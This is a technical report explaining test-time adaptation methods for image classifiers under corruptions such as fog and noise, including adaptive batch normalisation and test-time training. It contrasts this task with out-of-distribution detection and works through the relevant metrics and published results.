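# Test-time adaptation for accuracy under corruption, and why it is a different objective from out-of-distribution detection

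## Two kinds of shift and the two tasks they set

Test-time adaptation methods update a trained machine-learning model while it is in use. They use the unlabelled inputs that arrive at test time to adjust the model's parameters or the statistics in its normalisation layers. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, and it usually aims to keep them accurate when image quality drops, for example because of fog or sensor noise. Out-of-distribution detection instead aims to flag inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data. A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold.

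The two fields share many datasets and networks, and they use some of the same words in different senses. A reader can therefore easily mistake a gain in accuracy on degraded images for a gain in the ability to detect unfamiliar ones, although the two tasks have different objectives. A small example illustrates most of the definitions needed to distinguish them.

### Four photographs

Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of dogs, cats and horses in clear weather, then gives it four new photographs: a dog in clear weather, a dog in fog, a fox in clear weather and a fox in fog. Dog is a known class because it is in the training data, while fox is an unknown class.

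In fog the dog looks different, but the right answer is still "dog". This is covariate shift: the inputs change in appearance while their correct labels stay the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the condition as

$$P^{tr}(X) \neq P^{te}(X), \qquad P^{tr}(Y \mid X) = P^{te}(Y \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label, and the superscripts mark training and test data. The clear fox is a case of semantic shift, the arrival of inputs from unknown classes. The foggy fox combines the two.

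Formal definitions of semantic shift differ more. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, but a change in labelling practice alone would also meet that definition. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) call such a change "concept shift" when the inputs stay the same, and give noisy labels as one example. For the fox, it is enough to use the simpler criterion in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes that were absent from training.

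*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as orthogonal axes, so an image can move along one without moving along the other. The four photographs show the four combinations of each shift being present or absent. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) name each combination in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*.

| Photograph | Class | Appearance | Name in Gao and colleagues | Desired output |
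|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, clear | known | as in training | in-distribution | "dog" |
| Dog, fog | known | shifted | covariate-shifted in-distribution | "dog" |
| Fox, clear | unknown | as in training | out-of-distribution | rejection |
| Fox, fog | unknown | shifted | covariate-shifted out-of-distribution | rejection |

Most of the confusion comes from the phrase "out-of-distribution", which describes the foggy dog in work on generalisation and the fox in work on detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, notes that research on robustness to covariate shift is often called "OOD robustness" or "OOD generalization". Gao and colleagues explain that an input is outside the covariate space in the generalisation literature and outside the semantic space in the detection literature.

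*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found that even detection researchers disagreed on how to treat covariate shift, though they agreed on semantic shift. Some studies left shifted images of known classes out of the test set, and others counted them as out-of-distribution. The paper treats the second practice as contrary to the aim of generalising beyond the training data, and it asks that detectors tolerate covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* takes the same position, reasoning that a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. From here on, "out-of-distribution" refers only to an input from an unknown class, as it does in detection.

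There is a reasonable objection to treating the foggy dog as an ordinary input. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues that a detector of covariate shift would be useful for a system operating at night, when the categories are familiar but performance is likely to fall. Such a detector would provide a useful warning about conditions, but a system that used the warning to reject every dog in fog would give up the classifications that adaptation tries to get right.

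### Softmax, entropy and normalisation

Both tasks begin with the same few numbers. For each input, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real values called logits, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the image of the clear dog yields logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The logits for the foggy dog might be 2, 1.5 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so "dog" is still the most probable class, but by a smaller margin.

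Prediction entropy condenses that spread into one number,

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i .$$

With natural logarithms, the prediction for the clear dog has an entropy of 0.52 and the prediction for the foggy dog has an entropy of 1.02. For three classes, entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to $\log 3$, about 1.10, when each class has a probability of one third. Computing entropy doesn't require the true label, which makes it attractive to optimise at test time.

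Two properties of softmax make detection harder. Its probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier must divide all the probability for a fox image among dog, cat and horse. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) points out that a softmax classifier by construction cannot return "none of the known classes". Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 1, −1 and −2 give "dog" the same 0.84 as logits of 4, 2 and 1, although the first set represents much weaker total evidence.

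Normalisation layers sit deeper in the network, and they are the part that adaptation methods most often touch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the kind that matters here, in order to speed up training. The layer standardises each feature channel (one of the many quantities that a layer computes from an image) and then rescales it:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta .$$

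The network computes the normalisation statistics, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, from data. It learns the affine parameters, the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, by gradient descent. The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

For example, a channel might have a mean of 10 and a variance of 4 over the training images, with $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. If a dog in a clear image produces a value of 12, that value is one standard deviation above the mean, and the layer outputs 2. Fog might lower the channel's mean to 4 and its variance to 1, so that the same dog produces 5. This is still one standard deviation above the mean for foggy images, but the layer subtracts the old mean of 10 and divides by the old standard deviation of 2, which gives −2.5, and then outputs −3.25. Later layers never received such a value for a dog during training. If the layer used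 the mean and variance of the foggy images instead, it would output 2 again.

During training, a batch normalization layer computes its statistics from the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy considered this dependence neither necessary nor desirable after training, so they fixed the statistics at their values over the training data. Several adaptation methods reverse this decision and use statistics from the test images.

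### The corruption benchmarks

By 2019 each task had a standard test. For accuracy under covariate shift it was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 algorithmic corruptions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three of the corruptions are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the whole set. Corruptions also vary within a severity; each foggy image, for example, has its own fog cloud. CIFAR-10-C was built the same way from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10,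 a set of small colour pictures in ten classes.

Each corrupted image inherits the label of its clean original, so the shift is nominally a covariate shift. At the highest severity, however, some images may no longer show enough to support that label. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing" and remark that fog often obscures the object's class. Some errors at severity 5 may therefore be unavoidable.

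Their summary measure corrects for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Let $e_f(c, s)$ be the share of images that a classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is then

$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c) = \frac{e_f(c,1) + \dots + e_f(c,5)}{e_A(c,1) + \dots + e_A(c,5)},$$

where $A$ is AlexNet, an early deep network that serves only as a yardstick. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, had an mCE of 76.7% in 2019. On fog it made 66% as many errors as AlexNet, and on frosted-glass blur 89% as many.

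Much of that improvement reflected higher accuracy overall, since ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet misclassified 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative version of the score, which subtracts each network's clean error first to measure how much corruption increases it. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Years of better architectures had improved accuracy on clean images, but corruption still reduced accuracy by about as much, which gave researchers a reason to look for remedies other than a better network.

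Papers report scores on these benchmarks in different metrics. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the mCE and the plain average of the error rates, which cannot be compared with each other. Papers on adaptation mostly give plain error or accuracy, often at severity 5 alone. They also start from different source models, meaning the trained models before any adaptation. In *Tent* (2020), a paper on the adaptation method of that name, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues started from a source model that misclassified 40.8% of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. The source model of Gao and colleagues misclassified 18.3% of CIFAR-10-C at the same severity. A method has far more room to improve the weaker model, so the size of a gain is hard to interpret without the baseline.

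Hendrycks and Dietterich also ruled out training a network on the 15 test corruptions. Test-time adaptation complies in that it uses no test labels, but it updates the model on the corrupted test images. An adapted model and a fixed one may therefore have the same error rate after using quite different information.

### Scores for unknown classes

The standard starting point for out-of-distribution detection is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which uses the largest softmax probability as the detection score. This score ranks an input whose top class gets 0.84 as more likely to be in-distribution than one whose top class gets 0.51. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still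 calls its score a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

Accuracy is a poor way to evaluate such a score, because a detector that labels every input as known will be highly accurate when unknown inputs are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random known-class input gets a higher score than a random unknown one. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, and it is 50% for chance-level ranking and 100% for perfect ranking.

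For example, four known-class images might have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and two foxes might have scores of 0.7 and 0.4. The known-class image has the higher score in six of the eight possible pairs of a known-class image and a fox, so the AUROC is 75%.

A system in use needs a threshold for accepting inputs. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs it accepts when the threshold is just low enough to accept 95% of known-class inputs, so lower is better. With four known images, the threshold has to fall to 0.5 to reach that level. It then accepts the fox at 0.7 and rejects the fox at 0.4, for an FPR95 of 50%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this measure to evaluate ODIN, a detector that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before computing the softmax score. With CIFAR-10 as the known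 classes and Tiny-ImageNet as the unknown ones, ODIN cut one network's FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show that a score can rank inputs well even when its absolute value is misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits assigned Gaussian noise to a digit with an average top probability of 91%. The AUROC for separating the noise from real digits was still 90%, because real digits got even higher probabilities. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC against photographs of scenes was 95%.

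One of their experiments fits poorly with the later definition of the task. They mixed recorded speech with noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains, counted the noisy recordings as out-of-distribution, and reported AUROCs between 98% and 100%. The speakers remained clearly audible, so these recordings were like the foggy dog in the four photographs, yet the detector was scored as correct for flagging them. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) later found that detectors built for unknown classes kept some of that sensitivity to covariate shift.

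Softmax thresholds also have a more basic weakness. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on digits and then fed it characters from the Devanagari script. The network gave most of the characters a high probability of being some digit, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them would also have excluded most of the digits.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the logits. Their energy score is

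$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i / T},$$

with the temperature $T$ usually at 1. Known-class inputs tend to have low energy, so in practice one thresholds $-E$ and accepts high values. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, $-E$ is 4.17; for 1, −1 and −2 it is 1.17. Softmax could not tell these two inputs apart. Liu and colleagues show why: the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For known classes the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, and in the sum the two partly cancel. They give a real pair as well, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number. The top softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

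With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six sets of unknown images from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only slightly, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the AUROC on texture images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. So the improvement was mainly near the threshold that accepts almost all known inputs.

The theory behind the score is less secure than these measurements. Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, and that ordinary training lowers it for training data. But adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes the energy without changing the usual training loss, so the loss alone cannot determine the energy's level. *TriScore* (2026) reports a related defect in which some classes have systematically larger logits regardless of the evidence in a particular image, so it first subtracts an average for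 each class. It still starts from the energy formula, which it describes as stronger than the softmax score in many large-scale settings.

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on whether the classifier labeled the known images correctly. Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) to measure both classification accuracy on known inputs and detection of unknown ones. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) defines the two rates behind OSCR, both of which depend on a threshold $\theta$. The correct classification rate is the share of known-class inputs that get the right label with a score of at least $\theta$. The false positive rate is the share of unknown inputs with a score of at least $\theta$. The OSCR curve plots one rate against the other over all thresholds.

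If the known image that scored 0.8 in the six-image example was a dog that the classifier labelled "cat", the AUROC is still 75%. A threshold of 0.75 accepts no foxes, and one of the four known images is both accepted and correctly labelled. A threshold of 0.5 accepts one of the two foxes, and three of the four known images are accepted and correctly labelled. No threshold can raise that share above three in four, because that is the classifier's accuracy. *OpenAUC* (2022) recounts that researchers have also used a single number, the area under the curve that plots the share of known images accepted and correctly labelled against the share of foxes accepted. Here the area is 50%. It becomes hard to compute when many scores round to 1 at the available numerical precision, because then no threshold gives a low false positive rate and the left end of the curve is missing.

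Gao and colleagues report all four measures for their unadapted source model, with CIFAR-10-C as the known classes and equally corrupted house numbers as the unknown ones. Accuracy was 81.7%, AUROC 77.9%, FPR95 79.5% and OSCR 68.4%. The model classified about four in five known images correctly, but at the threshold where it accepted 95% of known images, it also accepted about four in five unknown images.

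### What test-time adaptation may use

Adaptation to new data is older than test-time adaptation, and adaptation settings differ in which data they allow. Source data is the data a model is trained on, and target data is the data it is used on. Most of the differences in the table below come from Wang and colleagues, and the entry for source-free domain adaptation comes from Xiao and Snoek.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | When the model adapts |
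|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | labelled | before use |
| Domain adaptation | labelled | unlabelled | before use, on both sets together |
| Source-free domain adaptation | none after the original training | unlabelled, the whole set | in a separate stage before use |
| Test-time training | labelled, with an extra self-supervised loss in training | unlabelled | during use |
| Fully test-time adaptation | none after the original training | unlabelled | during use |

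Fine-tuning would need someone to label photographs of dogs in fog. Domain adaptation needs no such labels, but it needs foggy photographs in advance, along with the original training set. Test-time training uses unlabelled inputs as they arrive, but the developer must already have trained the model on a second task whose labels come from the images themselves. Fully test-time adaptation uses only the source model and the stream of unlabelled inputs. Wang and colleagues give practical reasons for this restriction: a company may distribute a model without its data for privacy, bandwidth or profit, and reprocessing the data during use may take too much computation.

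Xiao and Snoek use "test-time adaptation" more broadly, to include changes to a model's prompts, input samples or inference procedure as well as its parameters. This report does not cover methods that change only prompts, caches or outputs, because they don't change the model's weights.

Xiao and Snoek found that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift. Most of these methods also make the closed-set assumption that every test input belongs to a training class. A model trained on dogs and cats may then be tested on foggy dogs and cats, but not on a fox. Open-set test-time adaptation drops this assumption. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) describes it as updating a model on new data that contain both input shifts and unknown classes. The model then has to classify the foggy dog and reject the foggy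 fox, while updating on unlabelled images of both.

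## Adapting by normalisation statistics and by self-supervised training, 2016 to 2020

The earliest adaptation methods belong to two families. One replaces the means and variances in a network's batch normalisation layers with values computed from the test images. The other, test-time training, continues to train part of the network on each test image, using a task whose answers come from the image itself. Both aim to restore accuracy on known classes under covariate shift, and neither includes a step for rejecting unknown classes.

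### Adaptive batch normalization

In the earlier foggy-dog example, a layer using clear-weather statistics turned an ordinary dog value into −3.25, and switching to foggy-image statistics returned it to 2. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) generalised this correction as adaptive batch normalization, or AdaBN. They hypothesised that a network's weights hold information about labels, while its normalisation statistics hold information about the domain, meaning a collection of images with a common origin or look.

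Li and colleagues first checked whether normalisation statistics contain information about the domain. They ran images of the same classes from two collections, Caltech-256 and Bing search results, in batches of 64 through a network trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier using the means and variances from a single layer identified almost perfectly which collection a batch came from. The batches formed separate clusters in both shallow and deep layers, so they concluded that adjusting the output layer alone would not be enough.

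AdaBN runs the images of the new domain through the network, computes the mean and variance of each unit in each normalisation layer, and uses them in place of the training statistics. The weights and affine parameters keep their trained values. Because AdaBN does not use gradient descent, it needs no loss function or learning rate.

The benefit of AdaBN varied widely. On Office-31, a set of 4,652 pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon, a digital camera and a webcam, it raised average accuracy over the six possible transfers only from 75.5% to 76.7%. The transfer from Amazon to webcam gained almost four points, and three of the six transfers got slightly worse. The gains were much larger in a test of marking clouds in images from satellites with different sensors. For a model trained on one satellite's images, AdaBN raised the overlap score from 39.0% to 64.5% on a second satellite and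 from 14.5% to 29.7% on a third. In its basic form the method computes its statistics from the whole target domain, but Li and colleagues found that a single batch of 64 images was enough to improve on the unadapted network.

### Mixing old and new statistics

In 2020 three groups applied the idea to corruption benchmarks at about the same time. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argued that the usual evaluation on ImageNet-C underestimates how well networks can perform in many applications, because it scores each image in isolation, whereas a car in a hailstorm records many images under the same conditions. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, started from the fact that companies' servers often collect inputs into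 batches for efficiency, so the system can compute statistics on a batch before it has to answer. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published the third study, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*.

Statistics from a handful of images are noisy, so Schneider and colleagues mixed them with the statistics from training. For $n$ test images, with source statistics $\mu_s, \sigma_s^2$ and test statistics $\mu_t, \sigma_t^2$, the layer uses

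$$\bar{\mu} = w\,\mu_s + (1-w)\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = w\,\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{N}{N+n} .$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the training statistics, and $N$ is a pseudo-sample size, so the training statistics are weighted as if they came from $N$ images. Setting $N = 0$ discards them, and as $N$ approaches infinity, the layer approaches its ordinary behaviour.

Suppose a channel had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in training, and eight corrupted images give it a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. With $N = 16$, the training statistics get a weight of 16/24 and the test statistics 8/24, so the mixed mean is 1 and the mixed variance is 2. A value of 3, the average for the corrupted images, standardises to 3 under the training statistics and 0 under the test statistics. Under the mixture it standardises to about 1.4, so the mixture corrects roughly half of the shift.

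Whether such caution pays depends on how far the corruption has moved the channel. Schneider and colleagues derived bounds on the expected error of the mixed statistics, and in those bounds the error of the mean appears as

$$\frac{N^2 (\mu_t - \mu_s)^2 + n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2} .$$

The $N^2$ term is the bias from keeping old statistics, and the $\sigma_t^2$ term is the noise from measuring only $n$ images. In the example, $N = 16$ gives an error of 4.06 and $N = 0$ gives 0.5, so using the training statistics increases the error. If the test mean were 0.5 instead of 3, $N = 16$ would give 0.17 and $N = 0$ would still give 0.5. For the mean alone, the best choice is $N = \sigma_t^2 / (\mu_t - \mu_s)^2$, whatever the number of test images. Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 images are available. By this formula, that range suits channels whose means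 have moved by about a tenth to a third of a standard deviation.

Replacing the statistics removes the whole shift only if the corruption changes nothing except the means and variances of the features. Schneider and colleagues state this assumption and treat it as a hypothesis to test. It could fail because a corruption can also change the shape of a channel's distribution or the way channels vary together, and a new mean and variance correct neither. Nado and colleagues found that the correction brought the covariance of a network's features closer to its form on the training data, but a clear difference remained.

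Benz and colleagues give a more intuitive reason to expect the method to work, which is that the statistics record an image's style rather than its content. In a ResNet-50, two batches of different clean images had nearly the same statistics, and so did two batches of different noisy images. The statistics of clean and noisy batches differed more, even when the batches showed the same objects. On this view, replacing the statistics removes the effect of a corruption such as fog from the representation while preserving the image's content.

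### Results on corrupted images

Without adaptation, the standard ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% on ImageNet-C. Schneider and colleagues lowered it to 65.0% with batches of eight images and to 62.2% with all 50,000 images of the same corruption and severity. The corresponding accuracies are 39.2%, 48.6% and 50.7%. Even a single image lowered the mCE to 71.4%, provided that the training statistics stayed in the mixture. Without those statistics ($N = 0$), it took about eight images to do better than no adaptation, and 32 images gave most of the benefit.

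All 25 architectures that Schneider and colleagues tested improved, with mCE typically falling by about ten points. Networks already trained to resist corruption also improved. The best ResNet-50 of this kind went from 53.6% to 45.4% mCE.

The other groups obtained similar results. Benz and colleagues used 32 images to raise ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. They also adapted eight networks on CIFAR-10-C, raising the accuracy of each by 5 to 11 points. Nado and colleagues reported an mCE of 60.28% for their own ResNet-50.

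Nado and colleagues also computed statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches. This performed only slightly worse than computing fresh statistics for every batch. The statistics therefore have to fit the corruption, but they don't have to come from the images being classified. When they are reused, each prediction no longer depends on the other images in its batch. They also found that replacing the statistics in only the last normalisation layer performed worse than replacing none, which agrees with the earlier finding of Li and colleagues that domain shift affects every depth of the network.

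Schneider and colleagues conclude that changes in means and variances can explain most of the damage from corruption. Part of their evidence is that the distance between training and test statistics predicted a network's error well, particularly among corruptions of the same type. The recovery in accuracy supports a weaker claim. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly. Corruption lowers that figure by 36.9 points on average, and the new statistics recover 11.5 of those points, a little less than a third. Apart from any errors that the strongest corruptions make unavoidable, the remaining loss must come from changes that a new mean and variance cannot undo.

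### Where new statistics do not help

The clearest exception concerns networks trained on very large datasets. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, with and without pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

| Network | Training data | mCE before | mCE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, smaller | ImageNet only | 66.6% | 56.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, smaller | 3.5 billion images, then ImageNet | 51.7% | 51.6% |
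| ResNeXt-101, larger | 3.5 billion images, then ImageNet | 45.7% | 47.3% |

Pretraining removed the benefit of adaptation for the smaller network and reversed it for the larger one. Nado and colleagues saw the same reversal in a network trained on 300 million additional images. They suspect that such a large collection already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the training statistics describe the corruptions better than statistics from a small test batch. Schneider and colleagues similarly suggest that large-scale pretraining removes much of the shift in means and variances. Both pretrained ResNeXt networks were more accurate without adaptation than the smaller ResNeXt trained only on ImageNet was with adaptation.

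New statistics also fail when the test images have no shift in common. ImageNet-V2 is a second test set, collected in the same way as the original and with no corruption added. On it, test-batch statistics lowered the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.0% to 58.3%, because they replaced accurate statistics with noisier ones. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that earlier networks misclassified and that share no common corruption. Schneider and colleagues found that the error rate on it stayed above 99% with new statistics.

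They then tested this limit more directly by shuffling the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C, so that each batch contained a mix of them. Adaptation lowered the error rate of ResNet-50 only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A version of the network with group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image and so has nothing to adapt, had an error rate of 57.3% on the same set. On the ordinary benchmark the adapted network did better, with an mCE of 62.2% against 72.4% for group normalization. The advantage of adaptation thus depended on batches that shared one corruption.

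Every image in a batch also counts towards the statistics, which becomes a problem once the test stream contains unknown classes, such as the foxes. Nado and colleagues mention that Song and colleagues had used test-batch statistics for out-of-distribution detection in 2019, but that work concerned generative models, which model the images themselves and not their labels. The experiments by Nado and colleagues, like those of the other two groups, measured how well classifiers handled known classes.

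### Test-time training

Replacing statistics leaves the learned weights unchanged. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, instead update the weights by gradient descent, using a loss they can compute without knowing the image's class. The loss comes from a self-supervised task in which the network predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

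The network has the shape of a Y. Its stem is a set of shared layers, with parameters $\theta_e$, that extract features from the image. One arm, with parameters $\theta_m$, uses the features to predict the class, and the other, with parameters $\theta_s$, uses them to predict the rotation. Before the network goes into use, the developer trains all three parts together on the labelled training set by minimising the average of

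$$l_m(x, y;\, \theta_m, \theta_e) + l_s(x;\, \theta_s, \theta_e),$$

where $l_m$ is the classification loss and $l_s$ the rotation loss. This joint training is the method's main practical restriction, because it rules out adapting a classifier that someone else has already trained in the usual way.

When the network receives the foggy photograph of the dog, the single-image version of the method makes a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies, rotates them, and computes the network's loss in predicting the rotations. It then takes ten gradient steps on the shared layers to reduce that loss. The unchanged class arm classifies the dog from the updated features. Afterwards the method discards the update, so the next image starts from the jointly trained parameters.

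The online version keeps the updated parameters from one image to the next. It takes only one gradient step per image, but the updates accumulate, so the shared layers gradually adjust to fog as foggy images arrive. This is reasonable if the images in the stream share a corruption or if the corruption changes slowly.

Both versions are slow. Sun and colleagues estimate that the method multiplies prediction time by twice the batch size times the number of steps. With a batch of 32 copies of an image and ten steps, for example, classifying that image would take as long as classifying 640 images without adaptation.

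### When the rotation task helps classification

Learning to predict rotations better does not necessarily make a model better at predicting classes. According to Sun and colleagues, it does when the gradients of the two losses point in broadly the same direction. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and a gradient step moves the parameters the opposite way. When the two gradients roughly agree, a step that lowers one loss therefore also lowers the other.

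Their theorem makes this precise for one step of size $\eta$ on the rotation loss. It assumes that $l_m$ is convex and $\beta$-smooth in the parameters $\theta$, where smoothness means that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. It also assumes that neither gradient is ever longer than $G$. If, for some $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s \rangle > \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \eta = \frac{\epsilon}{\beta G^2},$$

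then the step strictly lowers the classification loss on that image. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the angle between two vectors is less than 90 degrees.

The reason lies in a standard inequality for smooth functions:

$$l_m(\theta - \eta \nabla l_s) \;\le\; l_m(\theta) - \eta\, \langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s \rangle + \frac{\beta \eta^2}{2}\, \lVert \nabla l_s \rVert^2 .$$

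The middle term on the right is the gain from moving in a useful direction, and the last term bounds the harm from moving too far. With the stated step size, the gain is more than $\epsilon^2 / (\beta G^2)$ and the harm is at most half of that, so the loss falls. This inequality needs smoothness but not convexity, which matters because the losses of deep networks are not convex.

A case with two shared parameters shows the effect. Let the classification loss be

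$$l_m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\theta_1 - 2)^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2\right],$$

which is lowest at the point (2, 1), and let the network start at (0, 0), where the loss is 2.5 and its gradient is (−2, −1).

Suppose first that the rotation loss has the same form but is lowest at (1, 2). Its gradient at the start is (−1, −2), and the inner product of the two gradients is 2 + 2 = 4. A step of size 0.5 on the rotation loss moves the parameters to (0.5, 1), and the classification loss falls to 1.125. Now suppose the rotation loss is lowest at (−1, 1). Its gradient at the start is (1, −1), and the inner product is −2 + 1 = −1. A step of the same size moves the parameters to (−0.5, 0.5), and the classification loss rises to 3.25.

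Even when the gradients point in similar directions, too large a step can raise the classification loss. With the helpful rotation loss, a step of size 2 would overshoot to (2, 4) and raise it to 4.5.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the condition is informative for a real network. For each of the 75 versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, one per corruption and severity level, they computed the average inner product of the two gradients and the improvement from test-time training. These quantities had a correlation of 0.93 for single-image training and 0.89 for online training. However, computing the gradient of the classification loss requires the true label, so a system in use cannot check beforehand whether an update will help or hurt.

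Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues later criticised the theorem on related grounds in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), although Sun co-authored both papers. They called its explanation "intuitive but shallow" because it replaces an unknown test distribution with an equally unexplained agreement between gradients.

### Results of test-time training

The table gives the error rates Sun and colleagues reported for a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. The last column is the average over all 15 corruptions.

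| Method | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Fog | Pixelation | Average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, fixed network | 8.9% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Joint training, fixed network | 8.1% | 49.4% | 27.5% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| Test-time training, single-image | 7.9% | 45.6% | 25.1% | 47.2% | 31.0% |
| Test-time training, online | 8.2% | 25.8% | 16.9% | 18.1% | 20.4% |

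Joint training alone accounts for a little over one point of the improvement, and ten steps on a single image add a little over two. The large gain comes from keeping the updates from one image to the next, as the online version does. Each corruption was tested as a separate stream of 10,000 images in random order, so by the time the model reached most images, it had already adapted to thousands with the same corruption. As with normalisation statistics, the best results depend on conditions staying the same throughout the stream.

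Sun and colleagues tested a milder form of that condition by steadily increasing the strength of the noise from the first image to the last. The online version's error rose more slowly than the fixed network's. The online version also had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions than a domain adaptation method that had the training set and all the unlabelled test images in advance. Their explanation is that domain adaptation has to find features that suit both clean and corrupted images, whereas test-time training only needs features that suit the corrupted ones.

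On ImageNet-C at severity 5, an 18-layer ResNet averaged 13.4% accuracy after ordinary training, 16.4% with the single-image version and 33.7% with the online version. The online version's accuracy was still rising at the end of the 50,000 images. Online training left accuracy on frosted-glass blur unchanged at 6.6%.

These figures can't be compared directly with those for replaced statistics, because the networks use different normalisation layers. A batch of copies of one image gives poor batch statistics, so Sun and colleagues used group normalisation. With it, the ordinary network misclassified 34.6% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images on average, compared with 46.5% for the same network with batch normalisation, although the batch-normalised version was slightly better on clean images. Studies that adapt batch statistics therefore tend to start from networks with more room to improve.

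The rotation task also doesn't help on some kinds of images. On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 14.7% to 21.6%, but on airplanes it added nothing beyond joint training. The shared layers learn nothing useful when the task is too easy or impossible. Many of the airplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and an airplane against an empty sky may look equally plausible at any angle.

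### Later self-supervised methods

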